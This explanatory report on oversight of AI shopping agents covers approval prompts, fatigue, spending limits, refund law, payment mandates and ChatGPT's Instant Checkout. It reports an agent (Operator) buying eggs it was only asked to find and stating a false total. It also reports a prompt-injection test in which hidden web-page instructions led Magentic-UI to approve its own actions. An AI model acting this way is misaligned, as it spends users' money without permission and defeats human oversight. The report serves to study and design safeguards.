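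People with standing rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so the approval rates leave out those strict enough to choose "never". This exaggerates the difference between the groups but does not explain all of it. Even if every action that a rule settled automatically counts as a refusal, people with standing rules approved 54% of overreach actions, compared with 40% for people who were asked about each action.

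Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later added participants only to the standing-rules group because it was smaller. This change is unlikely to have caused the result, because the differences were larger among the 94 people from the random phase, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. However, only 16 of those people had set rules.

Tiredness does not fit the results either, because the people who answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already dealt with the risks, so they read the prompts less carefully. Yan's experiment cannot test this, because the designs differed in several ways, including when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts they saw. A better test would show two groups identical prompts and have only one group set rules first.

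Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, but a traveller may be glad that the agent offered to call the airport, and 98 of the 109 people who saw that prompt approved it. The groups still differed when the call was excluded, with approval rates of 32% for people who approved each action, 40% with model review and 61% with standing rules. Nobody paid for the lounge pass, which may have made people in all three groups more willing to approve.

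Participants reported a high degree of control with every design, even though one let through far more overreach than another. A company that asked its customers how much control they felt would therefore miss this difference.

### When people stop reading prompts

Eighteen prompts are too few to show what happens after months of use, but research on computer security warnings gives some idea. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's visual processing of a warning weakened with repeated viewing. In another study, 53% of participants clicked through security warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords. Attention recovers after a break from the warnings, and changing their appearance also helps. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that most quantitative studies find that people dismiss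 such messages too often, but that some researchers blame misunderstanding as well as habit.

People who use coding agents have a similar problem. After enough prompts, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve.

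A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a software vendor whose blog relays Anthropic's results, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a model caught 937 (89%). The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making model review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

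Yan's participants blocked a much larger share of overreach, perhaps because "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easier to understand than a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, people approved a command without a clear indication of what it would do. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead automatically, in some cases because users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

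Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. An agent that learns a shopper's boundaries from her answers to such prompts could therefore mistake a hurried click for permission.

Fewer prompts save attention but give a person fewer chances to catch a mistake, while each prompt becomes less effective when there are many. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which ten are mistakes, spread evenly. Suppose also that its user catches 17% of the mistakes in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that, a simplified version of the testers' results. If the agent asks about everything, she catches on average

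$$5(0.17)+5(0.05)=1.1\ \text{mistakes}.$$

If a filter selects 40 actions for her to review, including eight of the mistakes, she catches $8(0.17)\approx1.4$ of them, slightly more than before, while answering 60 fewer prompts. But if the filter selects only six of the mistakes, she catches about 1.0, slightly fewer than before. She misses most of the mistakes in every case, so she needs protection that does not depend on her attention.

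Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simulated reviewer who gets tired. As the number of prompts increases, protection rises and then falls. Turan has not yet fitted the curve to data from real people, so designers can't use it to work out how many prompts are too many.

Software can also reduce approval prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment in which its actions can do little harm. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, cite Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A shopping agent could search, compare products and fill a basket in a sandboxed browser without access to the shopper's card. It would then need to ask only before placing the order, because a payment cannot happen in a sandbox.

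Many current products offer less choice than this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to approving actions is often review by a model that users have little or no control over.

### Microsoft's Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Microsoft prototype that combines several of these controls. Suppose a woman asks it to buy a charger for her Surface laptop. It first shows her a plan, which might begin with a search on Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, she can edit the plan before pressing "Accept". She can then watch the agent use the browser and take over at any time. She can also list the websites it may visit without asking her.

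Before each action, software called an action guard checks whether she has to approve it. The developers have labelled every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent must ask before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but not before scrolling, which never is. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because one click may enlarge a photo and another may place an order. A second model therefore examines each click and decides whether to ask her. A guard like this might have caught the click that Operator used to buy the eggs, if the second model had recognised that the button placed an order.

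Mozannar and colleagues tried Magentic-UI with 12 people, who had it order a Hawaiian pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium tickets at the same time. Nine found it easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it often. Several felt comfortable leaving it to run in the background because of the safeguards. One of them noticed that the aquarium's prices had not come from the official website but trusted the answer anyway.

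The study was small, most participants had recently used another kind of agent, and Mozannar and colleagues did not compare Magentic-UI with a version that lacked these controls. The study shows what people liked and found annoying, but not whether the controls would help them make fewer bad purchases.

### Asking before payment

Six of the 12 participants thought the agent did not need approval to put something in a cart, while four wanted to approve payments. Asking for approval only at payment is sensible, because a shopper can empty a cart in seconds but may not be able to cancel an order. It also replaces several trivial prompts with one important one.

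A single check at the end can be inefficient when a task has many steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. When the agent also paused for checks along the way, people finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred having the extra checks. An early check catches an error before the agent builds on it, and leaves fewer steps to search for the cause. An agent ordering a week's groceries could therefore show the list before it looks for substitutes and a delivery slot.

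Zhou and colleagues chose when the agent should pause by calculating how much time each possible check would save. The method assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, which is often untrue of shopping. In a pilot study, an agent picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants found it hard to judge whether this was an error. An early check still helps in such a case, but mainly because the traveller can say which hotel she prefers.

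### Showing what she is about to buy

A confirmation should show the item, the full price including fees, the return terms and any difference from the request. Fowler could have refused the egg purchase in a few seconds if the agent had first shown this confirmation: "One dozen eggs for $31.43, including $18.24 for delivery, fees and tip. You asked me to find eggs, not buy them."

The evidence for showing these details is mostly indirect. All of Yan's prompts included the amount of money or the recipient where there was one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much this information helped. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, nearly all the people who judged final sales wanted to approve them first. This suggests that the prompt should include the return terms, but the study did not test different prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether a user could recover from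 an action, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests green, yellow and red labels for how easily the user could undo it. Both are design advice that has not been tested to see whether it helps people make better decisions.

The details also have to be correct. In the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was that an agent's description didn't match its actions. One agent reported selecting 4 July as the start of a trip, while its screenshot showed 9 July. Operator's false total of $19.68 was the same kind of error. Software should therefore take the price, date and terms from the checkout page, not from the agent's summary.

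More detail will not necessarily help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found many more defects on some tasks than on others. A traveller could miss the 737 MAX in the same way. The prompt has to include the fact that would change her mind, and the agent can choose that fact only if it knows what she cares about.

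Warning her that something is unusual may not be enough either. People in Yan's experiment who used model review knew that the agent asked only when unsure, yet they approved slightly more overreach than those who saw every action. A prompt that states how the action departs from her request ("You did not ask for a lounge pass") gives her a more specific reason to refuse, but Yan did not test one.

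### Editing and grouping

A choice between "approve" and "reject" is too narrow when most of an order is right. Fowler, for instance, might have wanted the eggs without the priority fee and the tip. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting. Seven edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a preference.

According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of permission prompts for individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more mistakes. Either way, a plan lets users change the agent's course before it has done any work.

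Three people found that Magentic-UI did not incorporate their edits, so the agent should show the revised order before it pays. But three people also complained that they had to approve a change they had just requested. On a checkout page, the solution is fairly simple. The shopper removes the tip, sees the total change, and presses the button once.

Agents can also take up less of a person's attention by grouping small decisions. Two of the 12 participants said they would rather answer several questions at once than separately. That is very little evidence, and grouping can go wrong, as it did for the shoppers in *Beyond expert users* who received eight questions at once. Grouping probably works best for choices that a person can judge together, such as three substitutions in a grocery order. The shopper should be able to reject one substitution without rejecting the others, because an expensive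 mistake is easy to overlook in a list of cheap substitutions.

### Limits that the agent cannot change

A limit enforced outside the model still works when the shopper has stopped reading prompts, provided that the software recognises the actions it should block. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories so that standing rules could apply to them. In a simulation, it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Asking the user about cases it was unsure of reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%.

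Requiring the user's approval offers little protection if the agent can give that approval itself. When Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with its safeguards off, instructions hidden in a web page led the agent to log into its own control screen and approve its own actions. With the safeguards on, none of 24 simulated attacks succeeded.

Spending limits are easier to enforce than most rules because a payment system only has to compare two numbers. The system could also tie a signed authorisation to one order. The models that Shimizu and colleagues tested almost never exceeded a limit given in their instructions, so a limit enforced by the payment system would mainly protect against rare errors and attacks. None of these experiments measured how much money such a limit saves.

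A limit controls how much the agent spends but not what it buys. Yan used two versions of the traveller's day. Suppose that in both, the traveller had set a $40 limit for the day and let the agent buy anything within it. In one version, the agent books the $35 ride first, and the limit then blocks the insurance and the lounge pass. In the other, it buys the $12 insurance first, so the limit blocks the ride. The agent can still buy the lounge pass with the remaining $28, which leaves the traveller with insurance and a place to wait but no ride to the airport.

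## Cancelling, returning and disputing a purchase an agent made

The traveller whose agent spent most of her $40 limit on insurance and a lounge pass can still get her ride to the airport if she notices in time and the sellers let her cancel. The harm from a mistaken purchase therefore depends largely on how cheaply and completely someone can undo it (its reversibility). This is probably why people in the study by Shimizu and colleagues were so wary of final sales.

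### From a delay to a chargeback

The easiest safeguard is a delay before ordering. An agent can tell the user what it is about to buy and place the order an hour later unless she objects. If she objects, nobody loses anything, because the seller has not yet received the order. However, the price may rise during that hour, and she may not see the message. Fowler learned about his eggs from a credit card alert, but a delayed order doesn't trigger one, so the agent has to reach the user itself.

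Once the agent has sent the order, the user needs the seller's cooperation to undo it. She may be able to cancel for free until a deadline, or return the goods after they arrive. If she has no right to do either, she can ask for a refund as a favour. If the seller refuses, she can ask her card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the seller. Chargebacks are mainly for fraud and for goods that never arrive or don't match their description. If her agent ordered the wrong shoes, she has a weak case, because the seller sent exactly what the agent ordered.

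| Way to undo | What the shopper bears | What others bear |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before ordering | Risk that the price rises or the item sells out | Nothing |
| Free cancellation | Any price rise if she books again | The seller has to resell the seat or room |
| Return | Usually postage and a trip to the post office | The seller handles the goods and may resell them for less |
| Refund as a favour | Time, and sometimes a fee | The seller gives up the sale |
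| Chargeback | Time spent collecting evidence | Usually the seller loses the payment, and perhaps the goods |

Sellers recover some of these costs through higher prices, and agents could increase those costs. A traveller who doesn't yet know what she wants could have an agent book five refundable hotel rooms, compare them and cancel four. This would suit her, but if many travellers did it, hotels would probably stop offering free cancellation.

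### The same ticket with and without free cancellation

Suppose an agent buys a $300 ticket, and there is an 8% chance that it is for a flight the traveller cannot use. If the ticket is a final sale, her expected loss is

$$0.08\times\$300=\$24.$$

If she can cancel for free and has a 90% chance of noticing the mistake in time, she loses the money only in the remaining 10% of cases:

$$0.08\times0.10\times\$300=\$2.40.$$

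To do as well with final-sale tickets, she would need an agent that booked the wrong flight only 0.8% of the time, a tenth as often. Free cancellation is worth $21.60 to her on average, so it is worth paying $15 more for a flexible fare but not $40 more, unless she particularly dislikes risk.

The refund does not fully restore her original position, because the right flight may cost more by the time she books it. A $40 increase adds $3.20 to the expected loss with either ticket.

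The 90% also depends on the kind of mistake. A traveller can see a wrong date in a confirmation email, but other mistakes are less visible. If she approves each booking before the agent pays, she will already have caught the obvious mistakes, and the rest will be harder to spot. Suppose her approval cuts the chance of a wrong booking from 8% to 2%, and she notices only half of the remaining mistakes in time to cancel. Her expected loss is then $6 with the final-sale ticket and $3 with the cancellable one, so free cancellation is worth only $3.

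### Twenty-four hours for a flight

US law gives many air travellers a short window of this kind. *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment for at least 24 hours or to let the customer cancel without penalty during that time, provided the customer booked at least a week before departure. The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* (2013) is addressed to both US and foreign airlines.

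Each airline chooses whether to offer the hold or the refund, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*. If it offers only the hold, it does not have to refund a ticket the agent has already paid for, so an agent that pays immediately loses the protection. The agent should instead hold the fare, send the traveller the details and pay once she agrees.

Airlines also don't have to change a booking for free. If an agent picks the wrong Monday, the traveller may have to cancel and book again at the current fare. A refund to a credit card can take seven business days, so she may have paid for both flights until it arrives.

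The rule does not cover tickets bought through online travel agencies or other third-party agents, although these sellers can choose to offer something similar. An AI agent that fills in the forms on an airline's website presumably buys from the airline. If an agent's developer books through an intermediary, as Meta does with Duffel, the rule may not apply. The department's explanation does not mention AI agents.

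An agent that looks only for the lowest fare can give up this window without the traveller noticing. In the example above, suppose an online agency sells the ticket for $290 and doesn't allow cancellation, while the airline charges $300 and gives a full refund if the traveller cancels within 24 hours. Including the expected loss from a wrong booking, the agency's ticket costs $313.20 on average and the airline's costs $302.40.

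Twenty-four hours is also short for someone who used an agent to avoid thinking about the booking. If the agent buys the ticket at 11 p.m. and the user reads the message at 7 a.m., a third of the window has gone. Someone who asks on a Tuesday for a flight the following Monday gets no window.

### Fourteen days in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. If the seller doesn't tell the consumer about this right, the period is extended by up to 12 months. To withdraw, the consumer only has to send a clear statement saying so, which an agent could draft. The agent could also remind the consumer of the deadline.

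The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but can wait until the goods come back or she proves she has sent them. She normally pays the return postage. She also pays for any loss in value caused by handling the goods more than was necessary to check them.

Suppose an agent buys sneakers for €60 and chooses express delivery for €12, when standard delivery would have cost €5. The shopper pays €8 to send them back. The shop refunds €65, so the mistake costs her €15. The shop may keep the extra €7 only if she "expressly opted" for faster delivery, which is debatable if the agent chose it without telling her.

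Most of the purchases that companies use to demonstrate agents fall outside this right.

| Purchase | Can the buyer withdraw? | What the directive provides |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | No | Passenger transport is outside most of the directive, including the right of withdrawal |
| Hotel room for set dates | No | Exception for accommodation on a specific date |
| Concert ticket | No | Exception for leisure services on a specific date |
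| Fresh food | No | Exception for goods that deteriorate or expire rapidly |
| Shoes or a lamp | Yes | The general right applies, unless the seller made the item to order |

The exception for specific dates also covers car rental and catering. An agent could therefore book flights, a hotel, a car and timed museum tickets for a city break, and the traveller could not withdraw from any of these purchases.

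These exceptions make sense for sellers because a hotel cannot sell a room once the night has passed, whereas a shop can resell returned sneakers. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) accepted that the exception can apply even when event tickets are sold through an agency, if the organiser would bear the risk of the unsold seat.

Groceries are less clear-cut. The exception plainly covers fresh fish, but eggs keep for weeks, so a shopper could argue that they do not "expire rapidly". The 14-day right generally covers coffee and tinned food if the shopper returns them unopened.

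The right also applies only when the seller is a business, so someone whose agent buys a used bike from a private individual, as agents did in Anthropic's market, cannot use it. Businesses may offer more than the law requires, and many hotels sell rooms with free cancellation. An agent booking travel in the EU has to check each offer for such terms, because the buyer has no general right to change her mind.

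### Whether the agent's order binds the user

A user might also argue that she never agreed to buy anything. The European Union's directive has a rule on this that does apply to flights. Just before a customer orders, the seller must clearly show what she is buying and the total price. The button that places the order must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the order does not bind her.

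This should let a user escape an order that her agent placed by clicking a button labelled "Continue", but it may not help if the button was correctly labelled. The seller must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, and the directive defines a consumer as a natural person, so the user could argue that a click by software is not enough. But the seller may have no way of knowing that software clicked, and the directive leaves general questions about how contracts are formed to national law.

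The required wording also makes it easier for software to recognise the order button and hold the order until the user approves it.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets an individual escape the effect of her own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must promptly tell the other side, return or destroy what she received, and not have benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* is one state's version of the rule.

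But the electronic agent in this rule belongs to the seller. The typical case is a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into an automated ordering system. When Operator bought Fowler's eggs, the program was acting for the buyer, and the program made the mistake. A checkout page that lets the buyer review the order also counts as an opportunity to correct an error, so Section 10 would probably not have helped him.

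Section 9 of the same act generally treats the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. Fowler could still have argued that he never authorised a purchase, or relied on the ordinary law of mistake, though mistake is hard to argue against a shop that had no reason to suspect it.

Another part of section 10 could become more useful: it lets one side avoid being bound by an error if both sides had agreed to use a security procedure that would have caught it, and only the other side failed to follow the procedure. For example, a shop might agree to check every agent's order against limits the customer had signed. If it skipped the check and accepted an order above her limit, she might have a claim under this rule. The act is much older than shopping agents, so courts would have to decide whether it applies.

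If an airline mistakenly lists a first-class ticket from New York to Dubai for $1, it may cancel the bookings, according to the US Department of Transportation. It must refund the passengers and reimburse expenses they incurred because of the booking, such as a non-refundable hotel room. A traveller whose software makes a mistake has no comparable right to cancel after the first 24 hours.

### Proposed rules for digital assistants

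In April 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation, adopted model rules for software that works for the buyer, as announced in *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are proposals for lawmakers and have no legal force.

Article 6 of the European Law Institute's model rules, as explained in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), would require the company that supplies an assistant to have users confirm its decisions, give them a chance to object, or let them opt out entirely. Article 22 would limit the user's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

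Fowler asked Operator to find eggs, so under Article 22 he would have a good argument that the order was not his. Isford's 5:30 p.m. flight, which met only part of her request, is a harder case. A court would have to decide whether the agent malfunctioned or just chose poorly.

If the user does not pay, someone else has to, and the shop has already packed and delivered the eggs for an order that looked like any other. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too much. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some provisions could hold back innovation.

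The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers suppliers' liability to third parties. A shop could perhaps use this to recover its loss from the company that supplies the assistant. There is a good argument for allowing this, because that company can fix the fault for every user at once, whereas the shop may not know it is dealing with software. The argument is weaker when the user's instruction was unclear.

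None of this is close to becoming law. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, on standard contract terms for digital assistants. The project runs until March 2027. Companies could adopt such terms without new legislation.

The EU may also legislate through a planned Digital Fairness Act. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a February think-tank report, expected the Commission to propose the act in the fourth quarter of 2026. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer association DECO, calls for specific rules on automated contracts, including explicit consent, because people are too often unaware that they have made a contract. Even if the Commission proposes such rules, the European Parliament and the member states will still have to agree on them.

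### Google's signed authorisations

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records what the user authorised. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls each signed authorisation a mandate. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for that basket.

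Suppose a traveller is present when her agent finds a $440 flight. The seller prepares and digitally signs the final order. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. The traveller sees the order there and signs both mandates. This should prevent a false total like the one Operator gave Fowler, because the price the traveller approves comes from the seller's signed order.

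A hash, a string of characters calculated from the order's contents, ties the mandates to the order. If anyone later changes the price to $450, the new order produces a different hash and the seller has to reject the mandate. When the purchase is complete, the agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

If the traveller will be away, she signs "open" mandates in advance. These set constraints, such as a flight from New York to San Francisco on a given Monday for no more than $450, and specify the cryptographic key of the agent allowed to use them. They should expire as soon as the task permits. When the agent finds a flight, it signs the final mandates with its own key and sends them with hers. The seller and the payment companies use ordinary software to check that the order meets her constraints. The agent may not use her authorisation for another order unless the first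 one has failed.

AP2's first version focused on purchases with the user present, so signing in advance is a recent addition. According to AP2's website, working groups at FIDO, an industry body best known for login standards, will keep developing the protocol.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". They can show that the traveller approved a $440 flight, or that the agent paid $460 when her limit was $450. AP2 does not specify how a bank should use this evidence to decide who pays. AP2 also lets sellers rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's signature. The record is then weaker evidence that she consented, because it depends on the provider having obtained her consent properly.

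The record cannot prove that Isford wanted the flight. The agent writes the mandates after interpreting what the user wants, and the specification leaves that interpretation to the agent's developer. If Isford had signed an order for a flight on a 737 MAX, the record would show that she approved the flight, but not whether she would still have approved it if somebody had pointed out the aircraft type.

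Authorisations signed in advance can be as incomplete as any other instruction. If Fowler had signed one for a dozen eggs at up to $20 including delivery, the seller would have had to reject the $31.43 order. If the limit had been $40, the order would have passed every check, and the record would have helped Instacart defend the charge. According to the documentation of UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

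### American Express's protection against agent errors

A card issuer can also agree to cover an agent's mistakes. In April 2026, American Express announced purchase protection for errors by registered AI agents. Fortune (2026) noted that few people had so far used agents to buy things.

According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company will offer the protection "in the future", with full terms to follow. It will apply to US credit cards that American Express itself issues. The agent must be registered, and it must send the company a record of the cardholder's request that the cardholder has authenticated. If the purchase departs from that record, the cardholder must first try to return it where possible. American Express will then cover the full amount and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error.

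This could be valuable for a final-sale ticket because the traveller cannot return it. Suppose half of an agent's wrong bookings clearly contradict the recorded request, and American Express pays for all of those. The expected loss on the $300 final-sale ticket then falls from $24 to $12. Free cancellation still reduces the expected loss more in this example, but it depends on the traveller noticing the mistake in time. The published terms do not specify whether American Express will bear the cost or try to recover it from the seller or the agent's developer.

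Fowler's egg purchase might not be protected even if Operator were a registered agent, because the protection covers people who authorise an agent to buy something, and he had authorised Operator only to search. He could still use the ordinary dispute process.

American Express also warns that it may reject claims when the request is subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". A traveller who asks for a nonstop flight under $500 can easily prove an error if the agent books one with a stop, but if she asks for "the best flight under $500", she can prove little beyond whether the flight met the price limit. The protection would not have helped Isford with a flight on a 737 MAX either, because her request did not rule one out.

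## ChatGPT's Instant Checkout and the purchases people do hand over

Before American Express announced its protection, OpenAI had tried to bring chatbot shopping to a wide audience with Instant Checkout, which let people pay for products inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it in the United States in September 2025 and abandoned it about five months later.

Instant Checkout left the decisions to the shopper. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of a shopper asking for the "best running shoes under $100". ChatGPT showed her products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. She picked one, pressed the button and confirmed the order, delivery address and payment details. The seller took the payment, sent the shoes and handled any return.

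OpenAI called this a first step towards "agentic commerce", or shopping by AI agents. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* described the term as premature because a human still chose the product and clicked to buy it. ChatGPT could not have repeated Operator's mistake with the eggs, because it placed no order until the user confirmed it. Instant Checkout therefore tested whether people who look for products in a chat will also pay there, not whether they would let an agent buy alone.

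### From launch to withdrawal

The first sellers were on Etsy, a marketplace known for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI said more than a million merchants using Shopify's shop software would follow soon. Walmart (2025) announced in October that it would join, and gave restocking household essentials as one use. According to Search Engine Land, Walmart offered about 200,000 products from November.

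At launch, customers could buy only one item at a time, although OpenAI planned to add multi-item baskets. Merchants paid a small fee on each sale and, as Fortune (2025) reported, had to supply detailed product data if they wanted ChatGPT to recommend their goods. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout.

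In early March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed this and said checkout was moving to apps that retailers build for ChatGPT. On 24 March, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide", so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

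Shopify's merchants now complete sales in their own online shops, which open in a browser inside ChatGPT. Walmart introduced an app where customers can link their accounts and use its loyalty scheme. OpenAI may not have fully withdrawn Instant Checkout, because TechInformed found that the company's documentation still listed it as available to approved partners.

### Why so few people bought in the chat

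Two of the main sellers have said that sales were poor. An Etsy spokesperson told Modern Retail that the feature had not produced a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026). Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive vice president, told WIRED that the share of shoppers who bought was only a third as high inside ChatGPT as when people clicked through to Walmart's website.

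One explanation is that shoppers were still comparing products. An unnamed source told The Information that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* includes survey evidence consistent with this. In March 2026, the research firm asked online adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly used chatbots such as ChatGPT what they used them for. Asking general questions and researching products were the two most common uses, and completing a purchase was the least common. People also like to compare many of the goods sold on Etsy, such as vases, before choosing.

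Walmart's figure fits this explanation less well. The people who clicked through to the website had also started in ChatGPT, yet they bought three times as often. If unformed preferences were the main obstacle, both groups should have been held back. The website may have helped people finish comparing products, or perhaps only those who had nearly decided clicked through.

The comparison also depends on which shoppers Walmart counted. Suppose 1,000 people see a lamp with a "Buy" button and 30 buy it, a rate of 3%. Another 1,000 see the same lamp with a link to the website, 300 click, and 27 buy. That is 9% of the people who reached the website, three times the button's rate, but only 2.7% of those who saw the lamp. Walmart also sold only some of its range inside the chat, so the two rates may describe different products.

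A second explanation is that shoppers prefer to pay in a shop they know. Clayton Nelson, an Expedia vice president, told Modern Retail that Expedia's traffic from AI search is growing fast, but that he thinks travellers prefer to book with a brand they trust. Expedia's chief executive thinks so too. Landymore reports in *OpenAI’s Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster* that the company's shares rose 8% on the news of OpenAI's retreat.

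Walmart was the seller in both cases, so distrust of the seller cannot explain its result. Danker's explanation was that customers feared getting five boxes instead of one if they bought items one by one, and that some already had other items in their Walmart cart. Customers may also have been uneasy about paying inside a chatbot, but even a shopper who trusted ChatGPT completely and knew exactly which detergent she wanted could prefer to add it to her weekly order.

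A third possibility is that there was too little to buy. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said in March that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools. A month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that closer to 30 were live in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised a million. Finkelstein blamed the AI companies, saying in Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pulls back from in-chat shopping as ecommerce reality bites* (2026) that Shopify was waiting for them to let more merchants in. A shortage of merchants would explain low total sales, but not Walmart's low conversion rate or why Etsy sold little despite having millions of items available.

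The system behind the button was also unfinished. The Decoder, citing The Information, says that OpenAI had to set up each retailer individually and, as of February, had no system for collecting and paying state sales taxes. Forrester found that chatbots sometimes showed products that were out of stock or that the merchant had never meant to sell through them. An executive at a large specialty retailer had told Modern Retail in October that the feature needed live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up. Shoppers would be more likely to notice a missing coupon or an out-of-stock product than the tax problem, but the tax problem probably did more to keep merchants out.

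Retailers also had reasons to want checkout back. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, said that shops want to show customers their other products and that selling only the requested item reduces them to "replenishment mode". This fits OpenAI's statement about flexibility, although retailers might have objected less if sales had been good.

Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* raises another possible influence, OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. The companies announced the partnership, which includes a $50 billion investment by Amazon, on 27 February, and Forrester dates the removal of Instant Checkout to 4 March. But only the timing connects the two events, and The Information describes enough other reasons for OpenAI to stop.

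These explanations are hard to separate because each problem made the others worse. Shoppers had little reason to look for the button when few merchants offered it. The low sales then gave OpenAI little reason to build a tax system, and adding merchants was harder without one. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of paying in the chat by showing the same Walmart products to randomly chosen shoppers, giving half of them a button and half a link, and counting purchases among everyone who saw the products. Repeating this with a shared basket would have tested Danker's explanation too.

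Other companies kept pursuing AI checkout despite the failure. As OpenAI retreated, Gap announced that it would sell directly inside Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Retail TouchPoints reported that Microsoft's Copilot was getting a new built-in checkout for Shopify merchants.

### What people say they would let an agent buy

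Surveys are a more direct measure of people's willingness to delegate, but small differences in the question can change the results a good deal. Published figures for the share of people who would let an agent buy things on its own range from about 6% to 16%.

Differences in who was surveyed could produce most of that range. Suppose half of all adults use AI tools, and 8% of all adults, all of them AI users, would let an agent buy things on its own. A survey of all adults would report 8%, and a survey of AI users 16%. The wording of the question also matters. More people would presumably let an agent reorder their usual coffee than let it shop for them without approval, but a headline could describe both groups as willing to let AI buy.

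Some surveys ask what people have done. In November 2026 Caila Schwartz of Salesforce, a business software company, said that about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to make a purchase on their behalf, as KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* reported. That figure falls within the same range, but it measures use rather than willingness to let an agent buy alone. It could include a woman who approved every order her agent placed, and it would leave out someone who would happily let an agent buy but has no access to one.

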